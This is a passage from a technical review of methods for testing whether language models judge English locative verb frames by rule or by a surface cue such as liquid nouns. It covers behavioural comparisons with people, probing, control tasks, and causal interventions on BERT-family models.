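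They write that their findings refute a rule-based explanation for these nouns, but that claim is too strong. For "-ive", the best analogy model beat the best rule model by 2.6 points, which wasn't a significant difference. For "-ous", the lead was larger and significant, but the analogy model still missed about 30% of GPT-J's choices, compared with 50% for guessing between two endings. A different rule model might close the gap.

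Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-J with people is more useful for judging shortcuts. They report that both use analogy, but people generalise over types while GPT-J generalises over tokens, which makes its predictions worse. One very common word can therefore sway the model more than it sways a person.

The same difference could decide a locative judgement. Suppose "pilk" is equally similar to "pour", which occurs 1,000 times in some text, and to "spray", "squirt" and "splash", which occur 100 times each. Only the last three alternate, so a learner that counts types would put the support for the with-frame at 3/4, or 0.75, and accept "pilk the wall with water". A learner that counts tokens would put it at 300/1,300, or 0.23, and would probably reject the phrase.

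### When an analogy is a shortcut

Analogy depends on a measure of similarity, which a surface cue can provide. If pilking means squirting a liquid out of a tube, the verb resembles "spray" in the force involved and "pour" in the kind of substance. A learner that compares verbs by how the liquid moves will extend "pilk" to the with-frame, while one that compares them by the nouns they occur with will find "pour" just as close as "spray". Both learners judge similarity by degree and become less certain as verbs become less familiar, so a gradual decline in certainty can't by itself distinguish a legitimate analogy from a shortcut.

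If no strict rule exists to set against the cue, people's judgements of the same items have to take its place. The evaluator teaches people and the model the same invented verbs from the same sentences, then asks both about the same held-out frames. These invented figures give the share of with-frame sentences accepted for new verbs that ought to alternate:

| New verb and noun | People | Model |
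|---|---|---|
| Close to a trained verb, solid | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Close to a trained verb, liquid | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Far from any trained verb, solid | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Far from any trained verb, liquid | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With solids, the model's acceptance falls by 0.20 as the verbs become less familiar. People's acceptance falls by the same amount, so there is no reason to call this a shortcut. With liquids, the model's acceptance falls by 0.55. People don't show the extra 0.35 drop, which appears where the model has no similar verb to use and relies on the noun instead. A test with familiar verbs would have missed most of this extra drop. The full design also needs new verbs that people reject in the with-frame, because a model that is simply less likely to accept any unfamiliar verb would do well on those.

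Few of the studies of held-out items have such data. Thrush and colleagues, Howitt and colleagues, and Lan and colleagues relied on linguists' descriptions of English. Misra and Kim compared only the direction of their networks' effects with published results on children. Collecting ratings is especially important for invented verbs, because no dictionary or corpus records which frames they allow. If half the speakers accept "pilk the wall with water" and half reject it, neither answer from the model is an error.

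A model's agreement with people is most informative on verbs where different analogies predict different answers. An evaluator could include invented verbs whose neighbours favour one frame when counted by type and the other when counted by token. The test could also include verbs that describe motion like that of "spray" but usually occur with the same nouns as "pour". To match people on these verbs, a model would have to compare verbs in much the same way as people do.

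## Probing and changing the model's internal representations

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can study more directly how the model compares verbs, by examining the numbers it computes between receiving a sentence and producing a verdict. BERT-base has 12 layers, and each layer represents every word in the sentence as a list of 768 numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to identify a property from these lists, such as whether a verb allows the with-frame. An intervention changes the lists to test whether the model's verdicts change as predicted.

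### Training a probe

The evaluator runs a set of sentences through the model, saves the representation *h* of each verb at one layer, and labels the verbs. A linear probe then computes

$$p(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, and the model itself stays frozen. The evaluator scores the probe on verbs kept out of its training and usually repeats the procedure at every layer.

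High accuracy from a linear probe means that a flat boundary separates the two kinds of verb in the full 768-dimensional space, which Veres and Sampson's two-dimensional plot couldn't establish. But this only shows that a probe trained on labelled examples can extract the distinction from the model's representations, and the model's outputs may depend on different information.

### Verb frames in words and in sentences

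In *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings*, Kann and colleagues trained probes on 310 locative verbs, of which 90 allow the with-frame and 81 the into-frame. Each verb had the same list of numbers in every sentence. With GloVe embeddings, which summarise which words occur near each other in 6 billion words of text, the probe's MCC was 0.585 for the with-frame but only 0.145 for the into-frame. Its accuracy on the into-frame was 73.4%, slightly below the 74.6% it would have scored by always answering "no". The embeddings therefore contained a fair amount of information about which verbs allow the with-frame, but very little about which allow the into-frame.

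One study trained a probe on 5,127 generated locative sentences to separate acceptable from unacceptable ones. The training and test sentences used different groups of verbs and nouns, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising particular words. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.323, the lowest score for any of the five alternations in the study, although locatives made up more than half of all the sentences. Adding CoLA's sentences to the training data lowered the score to 0.261.

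Sentences are harder partly because whether they are acceptable depends on the combination of verb and frame. Suppose a linear probe adds a score for the verb to a score for the frame. It has to score the into-frame higher to accept "pour water into the glass" and reject "\*pour the glass with water", but it has to score the with-frame higher to accept "fill the glass with water" and reject "\*fill water into the glass". No set of scores does both, so a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already combined the verb with the frame, or if some other cue predicts the labels. Kann and colleagues' probe had a hidden layer, so it could do some of the combining itself, but it still did badly.

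Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, repeated both tests with linear probes on newer models, including DeBERTa, another relative of BERT. None of these models had been fine-tuned on acceptability. The table gives the MCC at each model's best layer. The top row gives the earlier study's results with embeddings from a small LSTM, as Yi and colleagues report them.

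| Model | Verbs, with-frame | Verbs, into-frame | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, earlier study | 0.645 | 0.253 | 0.323 |
| BERT | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.625 |
| DeBERTa | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.704 |
| ELECTRA | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.830 |
| RoBERTa | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.470 |

Sentence scores, averaged over all the alternations, rose substantially between the lowest four layers and the middle ones. That fits the idea that a network needs several layers to combine a verb with its frame. For locative sentences, BERT scored highest at layer 10 and ELECTRA at layer 12, but RoBERTa scored highest at layer 5.

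The probe's scores for individual verbs are suspiciously high, possibly because of how the team built the verb representations. They ran each verb through the model only in acceptable sentences and averaged the results, so "pour" appeared only in the into-frame and "fill" only in the with-frame. A word's representation in context reflects its neighbours, so the average for "pour" probably contained information about "into", which the probe could have used to classify the verb. Using the same mixture of frames for every verb would remove this problem.

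The sentence scores are more informative because the test included unacceptable sentences. Yi and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA did best because its pretraining task, spotting replaced words, resembles judging acceptability. Yet when Veres and Sampson tested an ELECTRA-base classifier fine-tuned on CoLA, it scored only 0.11 and 0.30 on their one-frame verbs. One explanation is that pretraining had given ELECTRA information about locatives that fine-tuning on CoLA didn't train it to use. Another is that the probe learned the contrast from the roughly 2,500 labelled locatives in its own training data.

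### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. For the with-frame, the evaluator could toss a coin for each verb:

| Verb | Allows the with-frame | Control label |
|---|---|---|
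| fill | yes | no |
| spray | yes | yes |
| pour | no | yes |
| drip | no | no |

Nothing about the verbs' grammar predicts the control labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which verb has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

If a linear probe gets 90% of the real labels and 60% of the control labels right, its selectivity is the difference, 30 points. A larger probe that gets 92% and 88% right has a selectivity of 4 points, so it could have reached most of its 92% by memorising verbs.

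Hewitt and Liang found this pattern when they probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on the real task.

Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise.

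A probe can beat chance on a control task only for words that also occurred in its training data, which limits what we can learn from Yi and colleagues' control task. For BERT and the with-frame, they reported an accuracy of 0.985 on the real labels and a selectivity of 0.420, which implies an accuracy of 0.565 on the random labels. But they gave each verb a single representation and tested the probe on verbs it hadn't trained on, so no probe could have predicted the random labels better than chance. Guessing "yes" and "no" in proportion to their frequency would score about 0.585. The high selectivity was therefore nearly guaranteed and doesn't rule out leakage from the frames.

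Other researchers object to the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) considers it too unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas its control label never changes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the researchers' other tests had suggested the opposite. They question the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. This worry seems fair, since a representation that identifies each word clearly makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn.

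Description length, which Lovering and colleagues used to measure extractability, avoids some of these difficulties because it reflects both a probe's accuracy and how hard that accuracy is to achieve. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied it to Hewitt and Liang's task. On one layer of ELMo, a large probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, but encoding the random labels took 515 kilobits, more than five times the 96 needed for the real ones.

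### Probing for the rule and the cue separately

A probe for the rule needs sentences from the crossed design, because on matching items alone it could succeed by reading the cue. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* follows Lovering and colleagues in building a separate dataset for each feature. In locative terms, the data for the two probes would be:

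- **Rule:** "fill the bucket with gravel" against "\*pour the bucket with gravel". Every noun is a solid.
- **Cue:** "\*pour the bucket with gravel" against "\*pour the bucket with water". Every verb forbids the frame.

If a probe for the rule is trained only on sentences about solids, it might not work on liquids, so the evaluator should also test it on "fill the bucket with water" and "\*pour the bucket with water". The probe's result can also depend on the random seed. Across ten set-ups in the reinforcement learning study, the ratio of the cue's description length to the rule's ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. In one set-up, the standard deviation over five probe runs was a fifth of the ratio.

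The evaluator runs both probes before and after fine-tuning. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 labels, which would take 1,000 bits to send by guessing. Before fine-tuning, the probes reduce this to 300 bits for the rule labels and 100 for the cue labels. If the rule labels take 800 bits at every layer after fine-tuning, the rule has become much harder to extract, and the classifier is unlikely to rely on it. If they still take 300 bits, the classifier might use the rule or ignore it.

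A shorter description length for the cue is just as hard to interpret. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) probed models trained not to rely on surface cues such as word overlap and negation, and found that the training made the cues easier to extract. However, *MultiContrievers* (2024) describes work in which the ease of extracting gender from a language model predicted how biased its decisions were. Extractability may help predict which feature a model will come to use, but an evaluator can't infer from it alone which feature a particular trained model is using.

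### Control verbs and the gap between probes and behaviour

In "John told Mary to leave", the person leaving is Mary, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call the first pattern object control and the second subject control. A model that always chose the noun nearest to "leave" would get the first sentence right and the second wrong. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses this contrast to look for information that a model has but doesn't use.

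Lu and colleagues wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half with each kind of control. They asked models who was understood to act, comparing the probabilities of the two names, and trained linear probes to pick the right name from the internal representations. The gap between answers and probes was largest for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small chat model, which answered 25.0% of the subject-control questions correctly, while the best probe reached 90.3%. Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the right paraphrase for 58.3% of the subject-control sentences, while its best probe reached 100%. They conclude that the models represent who acts but favour surface shortcuts when they answer.

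Their own checks weaken both examples. They retrained the probes with each control verb held out in turn. For the small model, accuracy on subject control fell from 90.3% to 47.2%, about chance, so the probe had apparently learned which verbs in the set behave like "promise". The test was demanding because all eight German subject-control sentences used the same verb, so holding it out removed all of them from the training set. Still, without better accuracy on new verbs, there is little reason to say that the small model represented the relation at all.

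The large model's probe did generalise, scoring 97.2% on held-out verbs, but here the behavioural result is in doubt. When Lu and colleagues presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results, the model got 93.8% of the subject-control items right in one format and 95.8% in another, slightly more than on object control. In a third format it got only 50.0%. The gap between probe and behaviour therefore depends heavily on how the question is asked, as it did when researchers prompted models for grammaticality judgements.

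The nearest-noun explanation also fits some of the data badly. The small model without instruction training answered 70.8% of the subject-control questions correctly but only 37.5% of the object-control ones. A preference for the nearest noun would have produced the opposite pattern. The study is a useful example of comparing probes with behaviour on the same items, but its evidence for a shortcut is mixed.

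### Removing a property

If a model uses a property, deleting it should change what the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete a property as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations.
2. Remove the part of each representation that lies along the probe's direction *w*:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

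3. Train a new probe on the result, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Pass the cleaned representations to the rest of the model and measure the change in its behaviour.

Removing any directions can damage a model, so they compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The table shows how the removals affected BERT's accuracy at identifying the word at a given position, which was about 94% beforehand.

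| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

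The probes easily detected where phrases start and end, yet removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model, although they tested only six properties, which is too few to say much about a correlation.

These figures come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's pretraining, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random information lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word. It may also have used them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

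The evidence that grammatical relations matter is weaker. Removing 738 of the representation's 768 directions leaves almost nothing of it, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When words were hidden, accuracy was 4.7% with both kinds of removal.

Deleting one property can also delete others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other information. The same problem would arise with locatives. "Pour" and "drip" nearly always go with liquids, so deleting the liquid property from a verb's representation could also delete information about which frames the verb allows. An evaluator should confirm that a probe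 for the rule works as well after the deletion as before.

### Reversing a property

Deleting a property from a model's representations shows whether the property matters, but a theory of grammar usually also predicts the direction of the effect. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should agree with "skater", because the verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If a model uses the clause's boundaries, making it treat the missing verb as part of the clause should make it choose "are", to agree with "officers".

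Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this in BERT. They used the same repeated probing to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. A representation *h* then splits into a part along those directions and a remainder *h*<sub>N</sub>, which the intervention leaves alone. If each direction *w*<sub>i</sub> has length 1 and points towards "inside", the two altered versions are

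$$h_{\text{inside}} = h_N + \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i, \qquad h_{\text{outside}} = h_N - \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i$$

All eight probes classify the first version as inside the clause and the second as outside it. The constant α sets the strength of the change. Ravfogel and colleagues set it to 4, so if a word's value along one direction was −0.5, the first version would make it +2. They trained the probes only on past-tense sentences, where most verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, to keep information about agreement out of the directions.

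The researchers stated their predictions in advance and measured the probability of the wrong verb, counting only "is" and "are". It averaged about 8% before the intervention. Marking the missing verb as inside the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Marking the verb as outside lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error. BERT already got most of these sentences right, so there was little room for improvement. In the sentences it had originally got wrong, marking the verb as outside lowered this probability by up to 16 points.

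As the theory predicts, the changes had no significant effect when both nouns were singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Random directions produced only small changes with no clear pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT represents clause boundaries partly in a way that is shared across clause types.

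Probes detected clause boundaries accurately at every layer, but the interventions had the predicted effect only in the middle layers (5 to 8). Ravfogel and colleagues warn against concluding too much from the layers where the interventions had no effect. Their probes were linear, but the network's later layers aren't, so the model could use information about clause boundaries in a form that the interventions don't change.

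### Swapping representations between sentences

Instead of multiplying a value by 4, an evaluator can take a value that the model produced for another sentence. Suppose *w* is a direction of length 1 that represents whether a verb allows the with-frame. To give the sentence with "pour" the value from the sentence with "fill", the evaluator computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{pour}} + \left(w \cdot h_{\text{fill}} - w \cdot h_{\text{pour}}\right) w$$

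If the values are −1.2 for "pour" and 0.9 for "fill", this adds 2.1 along *w* to the representation of "pour" and leaves the rest unchanged.

The direction can come from a probe or be trained directly, as in distributed alignment search, which adjusts *w* until the swap makes the model respond to one sentence as it would to the other. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts compared this method with others in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks for testing interventions, and report that it performed very well. They also used interventions to track how models learn, during training, which contexts allow words like "ever" and how fillers are linked to gaps.

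*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses interventions to study fillers and gaps, following the same logic as Ravfogel and colleagues' test across types of relative clause. If a direction learned from "I know what Mary bought" also controls whether the model expects a gap in a cleft, the model handles the two constructions partly through the same representation. The study found such shared structure. Howitt and colleagues had concluded from behavioural tests that their LSTM learned each construction separately, but a model can have a shared internal direction and still behave unevenly across constructions. A shared direction could also be fairly shallow. It might record only that a displaced phrase has appeared and an object is now less likely, which would hold in most filler-gap sentences but would not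 be a full rule about where gaps can occur.

In their study of control verbs, Lu and colleagues replaced a sentence's whole representations of both names and the final verb with those from another sentence, the donor. They compared donors that the model had answered correctly with donors it had answered wrongly. In the small chat model, correct donors fixed a share of subject-control errors 37 percentage points higher than wrong donors did at layer 26. On object control, the difference went from −35 points at layers 22 to 24 to +35 at layer 26. These figures are probably very noisy, because the model had made only 18 errors on the subject-control questions and 10 on the object-control questions.

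### What a shortcut predicts

If a classifier relies on the liquid cue, changing how it represents the noun type should change its verdict, and changing how it represents the verb's frames should not. A classifier that uses the rule should show the opposite pattern. The table gives the predicted verdicts for "fill the bucket with water", an acceptable conflict item.

| Change to the representation | Classifier uses the rule | Classifier uses the cue |
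|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts | Rejects |
| Liquid changed to solid | Accepts | Accepts |
| Verb changed to one that forbids the frame | Rejects | Rejects |

The classifier that uses the cue already rejects this sentence, so the change to the verb couldn't have lowered its verdict. The evaluator should therefore make the same changes to all four sentences in the crossed design and measure the model's probabilities as well as its verdicts. The change to the verb could show an effect on "Fill the bucket with gravel", because both classifiers initially accept that sentence.

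Most real classifiers will probably use some of each, so the effect of changing a direction should be compared with the behavioural results. The invented model in the crossed design accepted 40% of sentences like "fill the bucket with water" and 95% of those with a solid in place of the liquid. If changing only the solid–liquid direction raises acceptance from 40% to 80%, that direction accounts for 40 of the 55 points, or about 73% of the effect of changing the noun. The rest could come from other differences between "water" and "gravel", such as frequency, or from parts of the cue that the direction doesn't capture.

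The choice of layer also matters. Near the output, a classifier that follows the rule represents little besides its answer, so a probe for the rule may find only the answer. Changing the direction found by that probe would then change the answer regardless of what the classifier had used to reach it. Interventions on the cue and the rule should target earlier layers, at the noun and the verb, before the model has combined information from the two words.

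### When the intervention creates the effect

The main objection to these methods is that a flexible intervention can create the effect it is meant to detect. An evaluator who trains a direction to change the verdict can adjust 768 numbers. If the rest of the network were linear and there were only 100 training pairs, the evaluator could generally find a direction that produced any chosen pattern of verdicts, including a random one.

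*CausalGym* adapts control tasks to interventions for this reason. It trains the same kind of intervention to produce an arbitrary result unrelated to the grammar, then compares how well the two succeed. If the arbitrary version works almost as well as the real one, the success reflects the method more than the model. The evaluator should also learn the direction from one set of verbs and nouns and test it on others, because a direction that works only on "pour" and "fill" may have captured those two words rather than the grammatical contrast.

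Another problem is that large changes can push a representation outside the range the model normally produces. Lu and colleagues added a probe's direction to the small chat model's representations at increasing strengths. None of the model's 18 wrong answers on subject control changed, but at strengths of 3 and above, every answer shifted towards the option favoured by a position bias, regardless of who was acting in the sentence. An evaluator looking at only one sentence could have mistaken this for a successful intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues' sentences without relative clauses guard against such mistakes, since a change that disturbs the model in general should affect those too.

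The case for a shortcut depends on showing that changing the classifier's representation of the rule has no effect on its verdict. A missing effect is harder to interpret than a successful intervention, because the evaluator may have found the wrong direction for the rule. One remedy is to try the same intervention where it should work, such as in a copy of the classifier that has learned the contrast from added conflict items. The evaluator would use the same procedure to learn a direction for the rule in both classifiers. If changing the rule direction affects the verdict in the retrained copy but not in the original, while changing the cue does affect the original's verdict, then a flaw in the method is a much less likely explanation for the missing effect.
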